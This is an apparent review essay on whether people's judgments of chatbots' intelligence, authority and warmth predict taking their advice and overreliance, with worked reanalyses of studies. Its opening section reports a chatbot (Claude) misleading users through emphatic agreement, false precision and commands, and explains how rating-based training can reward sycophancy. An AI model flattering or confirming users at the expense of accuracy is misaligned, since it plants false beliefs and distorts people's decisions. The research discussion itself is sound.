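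Some of these features appear in real conversations that risk misleading people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. When Claude risked giving users false beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they said, sometimes in emphatic terms such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". The next most common way was false precision about things nobody could know. In some personal disputes, Claude divided the blame by percentage. When users asked how to act, it often gave numbered steps and direct commands.

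These examples can't establish that firm or precise wording made users defer. To test that, researchers would have to show some people the same answer without such wording. The same kind of experiment could test whether expressing uncertainty makes users defer less.

Some people may defer to a chatbot because it is a machine. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar coined the term *machine heuristic* for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Researchers can measure this belief by asking people how strongly they agree with statements about machines, such as that they are unbiased. A high score reflects perceived competence as well as perceived authority, since calling machines accurate is also calling them competent.

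The belief that machines are neutral has some basis. Lange points out that AI systems don't get tired and may be free of some human biases and conflicts of interest. But companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues note that this can reward *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. If Tom asks, "My boiler's finished, isn't it?", the chatbot may say yes partly because he suggested it, and if he thinks machines are neutral, he will take the answer as independent confirmation.

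In Dreyfuss and Raux's small experiment on choosing between a human and an AI, participants were more likely to want the AI for every problem when it had a chatty, humanlike manner than when it was a plain "black box". The machine heuristic would lead us to expect the opposite, but looking like a machine doesn't always increase deference.

### Assistants, managers and teachers

Companies can also suggest authority by giving a chatbot a job title, though such titles reflect marketing more than ability. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) gives the example of two therapy chatbots with nearly identical functions, one sold as a "coach" and the other as a "psychologist".

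In one of Yanit's experiments, 307 people saw the same screenshot of a chatbot called Nina, described to some as a "task assistant" and to others as a "task manager". On a seven-point scale, willingness to use it averaged 5.14 for the assistant and 5.46 for the manager. In another experiment, with 300 people, average willingness was 5.22 for an AI "teaching assistant" and 5.54 for an AI "teacher". Judging by the paper's coefficients, the higher title also raised perceived competence by nearly 0.4 points in each experiment.

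The result reversed when the task was managing a person's credit score. The 308 people in that experiment were more willing to use a "credit assistant" than a "credit analyst". Yanit proposes that people feel vulnerable when a lot is at stake, so they look for an ally and resent a machine that outranks them. But "analyst" may simply suggest someone who judges your finances, while "assistant" suggests someone who helps with them.

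No single experiment varied both the title and the importance of the task, so Yanit compared separate experiments, which also differed in subject and job titles. In a preliminary survey, people rated the credit task's importance at 5.44 out of 7 and the teaching task's at 4.98, a small difference to explain a complete reversal.

The effects of the titles are also small and uncertain. If we picked one person at random from Nina's "manager" group and one from her "assistant" group, there is about a 57% chance that the first would be more willing to use Nina. In each of the two experiments where the higher title did better, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.6 points. Yanit chose sample sizes suited to detecting an effect twice as large as those found.

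Yanit thinks higher titles work by making the chatbot seem more human, and therefore more competent. The titles did raise perceived humanlikeness by almost half a point, but the only evidence that this made the chatbot seem more competent is a correlation between participants' ratings. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues directly made a chatbot more humanlike, it didn't seem more competent. A title like "teacher" may raise each rating independently.

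None of these participants talked with the chatbot or received advice from it, so the experiments measure its appeal, not whether people stopped thinking for themselves. An earlier experiment by Jeon, which Yanit describes, comes closer to measuring this. It found that people were more willing to follow an AI's recommendations when the AI had a higher-status title.

### Authority in real conversations

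Sharma and colleagues looked for deference in Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They define *authority projection* as the extent to which a user places the AI above themselves, as opposed to treating it as a tool or a peer. They rated it at four levels:

| Level | What the user does | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | Treats the AI as a tool or peer | Disagrees freely |
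| Mild | Occasionally treats it as an authority on one subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly puts its judgment above their own | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | Treats it as a ruler, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on authority projection and six related scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe".

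Authority projection was rare. Anthropic puts it at about one conversation in 175 at the mild level, one in 8,500 at the moderate level and one in 3,900 at the severe level. Severe cases were more common than moderate ones, which wasn't true of the other things the researchers measured. This may be partly because the instructions list titles such as "master" as a mark of severe projection, and some of the conversations that used them did so in role-play or in computer code.

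Some conversations were plainly misclassified as moderate or severe. Researchers grouped 539 of the conversations with those ratings by the role the user gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. In the second most common group, users placed themselves above the AI and had it call them "Master". Under the instructions, these conversations should have been classified as "none".

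However, the definition excludes most of what this section has called perceived authority, because the classifier looks for explicit statements that the AI's judgment is superior. Someone who asks Claude what to do twenty times and obeys every time, without ever saying that it knows best, would be rated "none". So would Tom if he buys the boiler because the chatbot told him to.

The researchers' measure of handing over decisions comes closer to capturing these people. At the moderate level, users regularly delegated significant personal decisions or actions to Claude in about one conversation in 113, 75 times the rate of moderate authority projection. Some of them may have just wanted to save time, so this figure could overstate perceived authority as much as the authority projection figure understates it.

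### Whether deference goes with worse outcomes

Deferring isn't necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that people often defer to doctors for good reason, so they separately measured whether a conversation could lead to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really the user's own, or to actions at odds with the user's values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as regret. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and later wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

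Conversations with authority projection were more likely to carry these risks. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm became more common as authority projection became more severe. Authority projection and emotional attachment were more strongly linked with actual harm than the other two warning signs studied, dependence on the AI and personal vulnerability.

Part of the link between authority projection and risk probably comes from how the two are defined. The same model rated both from the same text, and the same words can count towards both. The paper's example of a severe risk to a user's value judgments, "I only trust your ethical guidance", also comes close to calling the AI an authority. Users also have more chances in long conversations to praise the AI's judgment and to regret its advice.

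Users' approval doesn't show whether their deference was wise. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed high when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

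Conversation logs can't show that treating Claude as an authority caused any of this harm. People in a crisis may be more likely both to defer and to make decisions they regret, whatever Claude tells them. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a user who has received fifty confident verdicts may start to say that Claude is always right. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't check what happened to users who never came back to complain, or to users who deferred and were glad they did.

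## Whether judging a chatbot intelligent predicts taking its advice

If ratings like Maria's 85 and Tom's 30 predict behavior, Maria should be more willing than Tom to change her answer when the chatbot disagrees. Colombatto and colleagues tested this most directly. They asked 410 American adults which mental abilities they thought ChatGPT had, and recorded how often the same people changed their answers to match its advice.

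### Forty questions about countries

In each of 40 rounds, participants chose which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. They then saw an answer labeled "ChatGPT's choice" and could keep their own answer or switch. The researchers had actually taken this advice from people who answered the same questions in an earlier study. This let them control the advice's format, keep its accuracy close to the participants' own, and ensure that nobody was more willing to switch because they had a better model.

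Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten mental states related to intelligence, such as knowing and planning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and relief. They also rated how likely it was to be conscious. About half gave these ratings before the population questions and the rest afterwards. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, with standard deviations of 25 and 19. This was enough variation to test whether people who rated ChatGPT higher took its advice more often.

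The study measured advice-taking as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched. The average was 58%, and the standard deviation was about 36 percentage points, judging from the paper's figures for each half of the task. An even spread of participants between never switching and always switching would give a standard deviation of only 29 points, so many participants must have switched almost every time or hardly ever.

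### Thinking, feeling and switching

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among people who gave it the same rating for intelligence, those who thought it more capable of feeling took its advice less often. The published equation for a participant's rate of switching, in percent, is roughly

switching = constant + 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × intelligence × experience

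It is tempting to conclude that experience matters three times as much as intelligence, because 1.04 is about three times 0.31. But the last term is an *interaction*, which lets the effect of one rating depend on the other. In an equation with an interaction, −1.04 describes only people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. (This assumes that the researchers entered the ratings without first subtracting the averages, as the large standard error for experience suggests.)

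For someone who gave the average intelligence rating of 59, each extra point in the experience rating lowers the predicted rate by about 0.45 percentage points (−1.04 + 0.01 × 59). For someone who gave the average experience rating of 12, each extra point in the intelligence rating raises it by 0.43 percentage points (0.31 + 0.01 × 12).

The two ratings also varied by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare them by standard deviation. An intelligence rating one standard deviation higher goes with about 11 points more switching (25 × 0.43), and an experience rating one standard deviation higher goes with about 9 points less (19 × 0.45). The figure for experience is especially rough because the published interaction of 0.01 is rounded, and the unrounded value could put the drop anywhere between 3 and 14 points. When the researchers analysed each decision separately instead of each person's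 overall rate, the coefficients were almost equal and opposite, at 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience.

Suppose Maria rates ChatGPT's intelligence at 85, Tom rates it at 30, and both give it 12 for experience. The equation predicts that Maria will switch in about 69% of disagreements and Tom in about 46%. Over 15 disagreements, she would switch about ten times and he about seven. But people who give identical ratings differ so much in how often they switch that Maria has only about a two in three chance of switching more often than Tom.

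There is strong evidence that intelligence ratings are linked to taking a chatbot's advice, but the link is modest, though Colombatto and colleagues call it strong. A typical difference in the rating goes with a difference of only about a third of a standard deviation in switching answers. Other factors must matter more, probably including how well people think they know the answer themselves, which the experiment didn't measure.

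The evidence on experience is weaker. Its p-value was 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers had extended the study from 200 people to a maximum of 500 after seeing inconclusive first results. Such an extension makes it easier to cross the threshold by chance. They therefore also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different explanations predict the data. It supported including both ratings in the equation, but the support was clearer for intelligence than for experience.

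Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see a system with emotions as volatile or biased, and so less reliable on facts. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons. Participants who rated ChatGPT high on fear or guilt may also have misunderstood what it is, and they may differ from other people in many other ways.

### Why following the advice didn't help

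Participants got 62.7% of the questions right before seeing the advice and 63.1% afterwards, a change small enough to be due to chance. We can work out roughly why from the averages:

| | Share of all questions | Out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicted the participant | 38.6% | 15.4 |
| Participant then switched (58.3% of these) | 22.5% | 9.0 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 11.4% | 4.6 |
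| Switched from right to wrong | 11.1% | 4.4 |

Each question had two possible answers, so every switch either corrected a mistake or created one. Switches occurred on 22.5% of all questions, and corrections exceeded new mistakes by 0.4 points, the gain in accuracy. So about 51% of switches were to the right answer. This figure is approximate because people who received more contradictory advice may have switched more or less often than others.

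The advice was 62.5% accurate, almost the same as the participants' first answers. When the two disagreed, each was therefore right about half the time, so always switching would have worked about as well as never switching. The experiment is a good measure of willingness to take advice, but researchers need formal measures of overreliance to judge whether people were wise to take it.

The advice also contradicted participants on only 39% of questions. It would have contradicted them on about 47% if their mistakes had been unrelated to the advisers'. Presumably the participants and the earlier volunteers shared misconceptions about which countries are large. A real chatbot's mistakes might be less like the user's, so it might contradict users more often, and its mistakes might look stranger to them.

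Participants who happened to get better advice didn't rate ChatGPT as more intelligent (correlation 0.05) or follow it more often (0.06). This isn't surprising, because the researchers never told participants which answers were right, so they could judge the advice only by their own knowledge of populations, which was often wrong too. If anything, participants grew more willing to switch, doing so in 57% of disagreements in the first half and 60% in the second.

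The people who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent therefore hadn't learned from the task that it gave good advice. They had formed most of that opinion beforehand, and the average intelligence rating was about the same whether people gave it before or after the population questions. But following the advice could have affected some people's ratings, because someone who has just deferred to ChatGPT twelve times may feel some pressure to call it intelligent.

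### Saying one trusts it and doing what it says

About 43% of participants were certain that ChatGPT has no conscious experience, and the rest thought it at least possible. Those who thought it more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take its advice more often. The correlation with taking advice was −0.10, so close to zero that the Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about a slight negative link. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no link than if there was a positive one.

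One likely reason is that consciousness ratings combine two opinions that have opposite links to taking advice. They rose with ratings of both intelligence and experience. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious because it reasons well may follow its advice, while someone who thinks it is conscious because it has feelings may not. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything, which would link their answers about consciousness and trust without affecting what they do.

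The questions also differed in scope, since trust in ChatGPT's advice "in general" covers recipes and cover letters as well as the population of Colombia. When the question was only about trust in its advice on the countries task, the correlation with ratings of its consciousness fell to 0.11. Frequent chatbot users didn't take the advice noticeably more or less often than others. People who often used social AI apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious but took its advice less.

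Stated trust seems to predict behaviour better when the question about trust is closer to the decision. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports how well three questionnaires predicted reliance on an AI in a study about how urgently someone needs medical care. These results are for the 146 participants who had first disagreed with the AI. The table shows them alongside those of Colombatto and colleagues.

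| What people rated | Decision | Correlation with taking the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Their general tendency to trust | Health | 0.07 |
| Trust in an automated system | Health | 0.24 |
| Trust in AI health advice | Health | 0.35 |
| Trust in ChatGPT's advice in general | Populations | 0.41 |
| Trust in ChatGPT's advice on this task | Populations | 0.58 |

With only 146 people, the difference between 0.24 and 0.35 could easily be chance. The 0.58 may also be inflated, because Colombatto and colleagues asked about trust at the end of the experiment, when people who had switched their answers many times could infer that they must trust ChatGPT.

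Unreliable measures weaken correlations, but this probably explains little of the gap here. From the paper's comparison of the two halves of the task, we can calculate that people's switching rates in each half correlated at about 0.78. This implies a reliability of about 0.88 for all 40 questions, which is high for a behavioural task. General trust was measured with a single question, so that measure was probably less reliable. If its reliability was 0.7, the correlation of 0.41 would have been about 0.52 with perfect measures. Even then, trust would explain only about a quarter of the variance in switching. Reliability over a few minutes also doesn't show whether the same people would switch next month, or on a different kind of question.

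Much of the gap is probably real. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between judging a system trustworthy, trusting it and acting on that trust. People can have reasons to follow advice they don't especially trust. In an experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones on average but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. Tom could buy the boiler for any of these reasons without changing his rating of 30.

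### What people say makes a chatbot trustworthy

Questionnaire studies also find that ability matters more than kindness. Lalot and Bertram (2024), in *When the bot walks the talk*, borrowed a model from research on trust between people. In this model, we trust someone partly because we are trusting by nature and partly because the other person seems trustworthy, which has three parts:

- *Ability* is being good at the task, much like competence.
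- *Integrity* is being honest and principled.
- *Benevolence* is meaning well towards us.

Trust then makes us willing to depend on the person, which for a chatbot could mean using it or telling it personal information.

*Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), an article from the University of Basel, describes two pilot studies with 313 people and a test of a model of trust in chatbots with 1,001 more. Participants read sample conversations with a fictional chatbot called Conversea and imagined using it. Those who thought it able and honest trusted it more. Whether it seemed benevolent mattered less as long as it seemed able and honest. People who saw it as more humanlike, or who tended to trust smart technology, also trusted it more.

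The result for ability agrees with Colombatto and colleagues' result for intelligence. Their list of mental states didn't cover integrity. Someone could think a chatbot brilliant but suspect that it flatters its users or promotes its maker's products, and that suspicion wouldn't show in a rating of intelligence. Benevolence differs from experience, so we can't infer from the weaker link between benevolence and trust whether people distrust a chatbot that seems to have feelings.

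The study also included an experiment in which some participants saw a personalised version of Conversea, which called users by name and referred to earlier conversations, and others saw an impersonal version. Those who saw the personalised version rated it as more able, benevolent and humanlike, and were more willing to use it, but they didn't trust it more.

If greater perceived ability causes greater trust, trust should have risen at least a little. The increase in perceived ability may have been too small to noticeably change trust, or personalisation may have made some people uneasy for other reasons. The chatbot didn't seem significantly more honest, so perhaps ability alone isn't enough. Whatever the explanation, making a chatbot seem more able won't necessarily make people trust it more. Similarly, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent no more money to a more humanlike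 chatbot in an investment game.

Greater willingness to use the personalised chatbot was associated with seeing it as humanlike and not with trusting it. But a user may consult a pleasant chatbot often and still ignore its advice. Lalot and Bertram measured only what people intended to do with a chatbot they had never used, so their study can't show whether its perceived ability or integrity predicts taking its advice.

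### The same pattern with other questions

Chen and colleagues came closest to repeating the result. In their second experiment, in August 2025, people who used language models no more than twice a week answered factual questions with help from the fictitious system Theta and rated language models on ten mental capacities. Those who gave higher ratings for reasoning, knowing, remembering and similar abilities agreed with Theta more often. Average agreement was 75%, and each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with about three percentage points more agreement.

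This test is weaker than the one with countries because participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own, so those who agreed with it may not have relied on it. But it suggests that the link with judged intelligence isn't limited to population questions or to the summer of 2024.

The experiment doesn't tell us much about feelings, because the five capacities that Chen and colleagues call "emotional" were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness. None of these is an emotion, and none is on Colombatto and colleagues' list of happiness, fear and guilt. Ratings for the five capacities had no significant relation to agreement, but this isn't strong evidence of a failure to repeat the negative result for experience.

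Chen and colleagues' videos offer a rough test of whether the opinion causes the reliance. The video that presented language models as companions raised ratings of their capacity to think, but its viewers agreed with Theta no more than other people did. In the first experiment, the video had raised these ratings by only about half a point. If opinions affect reliance as strongly as the correlation suggests, that increase should add only about 1.5 percentage points of agreement. The estimate for each group was uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction, so the experiment couldn't have detected such a small effect.

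Changing a chatbot's manner can change how often people take its advice. Mizrak, Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, asked 462 working adults six population questions similar to Colombatto and colleagues'. After each answer, an AI recommended the country the participant hadn't chosen. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, it first acknowledged their perspective and called their answer understandable. For the rest, it only noted their choice before making the recommendation.

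The friendlier message raised the odds that people would switch by 51% when the advice was wrong and by 80% when it was right, although the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. If 40% of people would have switched without the friendlier message, about 50% would switch with it when the advice was wrong and about 55% when it was right.

A chatbot can appear to understand why Maria chose Colombia without appearing to feel anything, so this need not conflict with the finding that people who attribute feelings to a chatbot follow it less. Kadambi and colleagues found a similar difference. Their chatbot raised trust when it showed that it understood users' point of view, but not when it shared their feelings. The friendlier message was also longer and more complimentary, so Mizrak and colleagues can't say which part of it worked. Politeness may simply make it easier to admit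 a mistake.

### Emotional and moral questions

Questions about population have right answers, and a chatbot doesn't need feelings to give them. Colombatto and colleagues point out that attributing experience to a chatbot might matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health. If Tom is deciding whether to forgive his brother, he may want advice from someone who knows what it is like to feel betrayed. Thinking a chatbot can feel could then make him more willing to listen to it rather than less.

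The available studies don't test this properly, though some come close. When Kadambi and colleagues had people discuss relationships or healthy living with a chatbot, participants thought it shared their feelings more than when they discussed biology or history (an average of 3.3 versus 2.3 out of 7 in the part of the experiment that varied warmth and competence). They also felt closer to the chatbot but didn't trust it significantly more. Seeing more feeling in a chatbot therefore doesn't automatically raise trust, even on personal subjects. However, this comparison is between topics, and people who see more feeling in a chatbot than others do on the same topic might still trust it more.

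For moral questions, how much a chatbot's warmth matters may depend on the stakes. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first talked about stress with a chatbot that was either warm or formal and efficient, then read its recommendation on a moral dilemma. When nobody's life was at risk, they tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In life-or-death dilemmas, they credited the efficient one with more capacity for moral choice and even more moral emotion, especially when it accepted harm to one person to save several.

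Judging a chatbot intelligent seems to matter in moral questions too. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about moral dilemmas that young adults might face. Those who thought language models more intelligent or likeable also thought them better able to tell right from wrong. The researchers deliberately left out experience, because people generally attribute little of it to language models. Neither this survey nor Zhang and Zhao's experiment measured whether anyone took the advice.

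Studies that do measure or ask about behaviour don't test experience attributions. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews some of this work, including a study in which people who had talked with an AI for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. In another experiment, people were much less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. People may therefore judge moral advice partly by the reasons given for it. If so, their opinion of the adviser may matter less than when they are given a claim without reasons, such as that Germany has more people than Colombia.

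*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested the effect of advice on a moral choice, a donation of real money. Participants discussed the donation with an AI or a human adviser, or received no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the three groups made similar donations.

Opinions of an adviser may still affect moral decisions despite this result. The human advice had no detectable effect on donations either, and if neither adviser could change people's minds about giving, a better opinion of one of them had little chance to make a difference. The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show whether the participants who thought most highly of the AI were the ones who followed its advice.

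## Whether these judgments predict accepting wrong answers

People who judge a chatbot to be intelligent follow its advice somewhat more often. This helps them when the advice is right and harms them when it is wrong, but a count of how often someone follows advice includes both cases. A person who changes their answers more often than others may be correcting more mistakes, making more new ones, or both.

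### Overreliance and underreliance

Suppose someone answers a question, sees the chatbot's answer and then gives a final answer. There are four possible situations:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | They agree | Switching is overreliance |
| Person wrong at first | Not switching is underreliance | Both are wrong |

*Overreliance* means accepting the chatbot's output when it is wrong and the person would have done better without it. *Underreliance* means rejecting the output when it is right and the person is wrong. A broader definition of overreliance, which *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls the traditional view, also counts cases where the person and the chatbot are both wrong and the person stays wrong. That person would probably have been wrong without the chatbot too, so the narrower definition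 is better for measuring the harm that advice does.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring the two problems separately. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

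Both rates run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates underreliance and a low RSR indicates overreliance.

In an invented example, Maria and Tom each answer 100 questions about boilers and disagree with the chatbot on 20 of them. The chatbot is right in ten of these disagreements, and they are right in the other ten.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the chatbot was right | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
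| Switched when the chatbot was wrong | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Switched overall | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| RAIR | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| RSR | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Change in number of right answers | 0 | +8 |

Maria and Tom follow the advice equally often. Their *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports alongside RAIR and RSR, is 0.5 for both. But Tom gains eight right answers and Maria gains none, because she is as likely to accept bad advice as good.

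The two rates add up to 1 for anyone who, like Maria, switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. If she came to trust the chatbot more and switched in eight cases out of ten, her RAIR would rise to 0.8 and her RSR would fall to 0.2. A sum above 1 means the person can tell good advice from bad to some extent, which Raees and Papangelis treat as essential to appropriate reliance. So a high opinion of a chatbot could make someone switch more often without making them better at choosing when to switch.

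That is probably what happened in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment with country populations. Their averages imply a RAIR of about 0.59 and an RSR of about 0.43, which sum to 1.02. So participants who switched more because they thought ChatGPT was intelligent presumably accepted more right advice and more wrong advice.

### Dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested how trust relates to both rates. The researchers had 223 dermatologists rate 24 sets of skin lesion images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The doctors then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had made it wrong on five lesions chosen at random. The AI wasn't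 a chatbot and gave no reasons for its answers.

The doctors switched to the right answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (RAIR 0.10). They kept their right answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI was wrong (RSR 0.86). Underreliance was by far the larger problem, since they missed 1,245 corrections and made 82 new mistakes. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, while copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

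The doctors moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, as measured by the weight of advice, which doesn't depend on the cut-offs for scoring an answer as right or wrong. The two rates add up to 0.96, which seems to mean that the doctors were slightly more likely to accept bad advice than good, but the scoring probably explains this. Any slider position from 41 to 60 counted as wrong, so a doctor who was right at 65 became wrong by moving five points, while one who was wrong at 30 had to move 31 points to become right.

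The doctors also rated their trust in the AI they had just used, on a five-point scale with statements such as "I believe in the system." Each extra point of trust was associated with a RAIR about 0.05 higher and an RSR about 0.07 lower. Doctors who trusted the AI more therefore got more help from it and also made more mistakes because of it.

Which effect was larger depended on how often each situation arose. On average, a doctor had about six chances to be corrected and between two and three chances to be misled. An extra point of trust would add about 0.3 corrections and 0.2 new mistakes per 24 lesions. More trust helped slightly here because the AI was more accurate than the doctors. If the AI had been less accurate than they were, more trust could have done more harm than good.

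The paper overstates how much trust matters. It reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in RAIR and 21% of the variance in RSR, but these figures look like correlations that someone mistook for shares of variance. When a regression has one predictor, we can calculate the share from the test statistic *F* and the degrees of freedom, which here are roughly the number of participants:

variance explained = F ÷ (F + degrees of freedom)

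Trust explained about 6% of the differences between doctors in RAIR (F was 13.9, and 13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 222) = 0.059). The square root of that share gives a correlation of 0.24. For RSR, F was 10.2, so trust explained about 4% of the differences, a correlation of magnitude 0.21. The paper reports a share of 5.8% for the weight of advice, where F was 13.6, which supports this calculation.

Doctors with more experience trusted the AI less. They were harder to mislead and harder to correct, but no more accurate than their colleagues. Doctors who were more confident in their first answers kept more of their right answers, but the researchers inferred confidence from how close the slider was to either end of the scale. A doctor who is right at 95 has to move the slider much further to become wrong than one who is right at 65, so part of that link comes from how confidence was measured.

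*Need for cognition*, how much a person enjoys thinking hard, was not significantly related to trust or to either rate. Küper and colleagues suggest that the task gave the doctors little to think about, since the AI offered only a verdict.

### Who checks the chatbot's answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants check a chatbot's answers, as people can outside an experiment. Participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with the chatbot's answer, which was right three times and wrong three times. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to search the web or use any other source,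 and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers. Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The published model implies that, after allowing for trust and other measured differences, about 90% of the remaining variation in the tendency to check was between people rather than between questions for the same person.

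Trust was the best predictor of who checked. According to the model, a typical participant with average trust in chatbots had about a 61% chance of opening an ordinary website for a given question. The chance was about 9% for a participant whose trust was one standard deviation above average, and about 96% for one whose trust was one standard deviation below. Trusting participants were also more likely to ask the chatbot itself further questions. Trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences between people in this tendency.

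*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a similar pattern. People who said they relied more on an AI system used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied less on the AI. Stated reliance correlated at 0.43 with following the AI's advice, a stronger correlation than trust had with either rate among the dermatologists. This doesn't measure overreliance, however, because following advice isn't in itself a mistake.

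Yazan and colleagues call their measure "prior" trust, but they asked about trust after the six questions. Participants who checked could have found that the chatbot was often wrong and trusted it less as a result. One participant wrote that the chatbots "were mostly wrong", an opinion about what had just happened. Some of the link between low trust and checking may therefore exist because checking reduced trust.

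The table shows the estimated chance that a typical participant would choose the chatbot's answer. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| | Chatbot wrong | Chatbot right |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant, neutral chatbot | 35% | 75% |
| Trust one standard deviation higher | 53% | 84% |
| Warm chatbot | 53% | 85% |
| Question seems one standard deviation harder for the chatbot | 8% | 39% |

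As with the dermatologists, people who trusted the chatbot more accepted more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Because the chatbot was right exactly half the time by design, these effects roughly cancelled out, and trust had no significant relation to their accuracy over all six questions.

The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one but began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. Warmth probably increased agreement in general, not only when the chatbot was wrong. The paper emphasises that the increase was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimates for wrong and right answers were almost identical (0.72 and 0.66 on the model's scale), and their p-values of 0.030 and 0.057 were just either side of the usual threshold. A general increase would also match the effect of Mizrak and colleagues' friendlier message, which didn't clearly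 depend on whether the advice was right.

Warmth also didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. By the strict definition, agreeing with a wrong answer is overreliance only if the person would otherwise have answered correctly.

The last row of the table comes closest to a test of perceived competence. Participants rated how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot, which amounts to rating its competence on that question. These ratings predicted agreement with the chatbot better than trust, warmth, confidence or familiarity with the subject did. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. They accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and were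 slightly less accurate overall.

However, participants gave this rating after they had chosen their answer. Someone who searched the web, found that the chatbot was wrong and rejected its answer would naturally conclude that the question was too hard for it. Rejecting the answer may therefore have influenced the rating as much as the rating influenced the rejection. To find out, researchers would have to ask for the rating before participants saw the chatbot's answer.

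Checking answers didn't reliably help. Participants who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, probably in part because the researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. They may therefore have done better because of other differences between them and the other participants, rather than because the tools helped.

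People who rated themselves as more familiar with seven terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. The researchers call this familiarity "chatbot literacy", but self-ratings of AI knowledge are only weakly related to test scores. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually relaxed about technology or unusually diligent.

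### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) were ones that people often give without any help. The researchers used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

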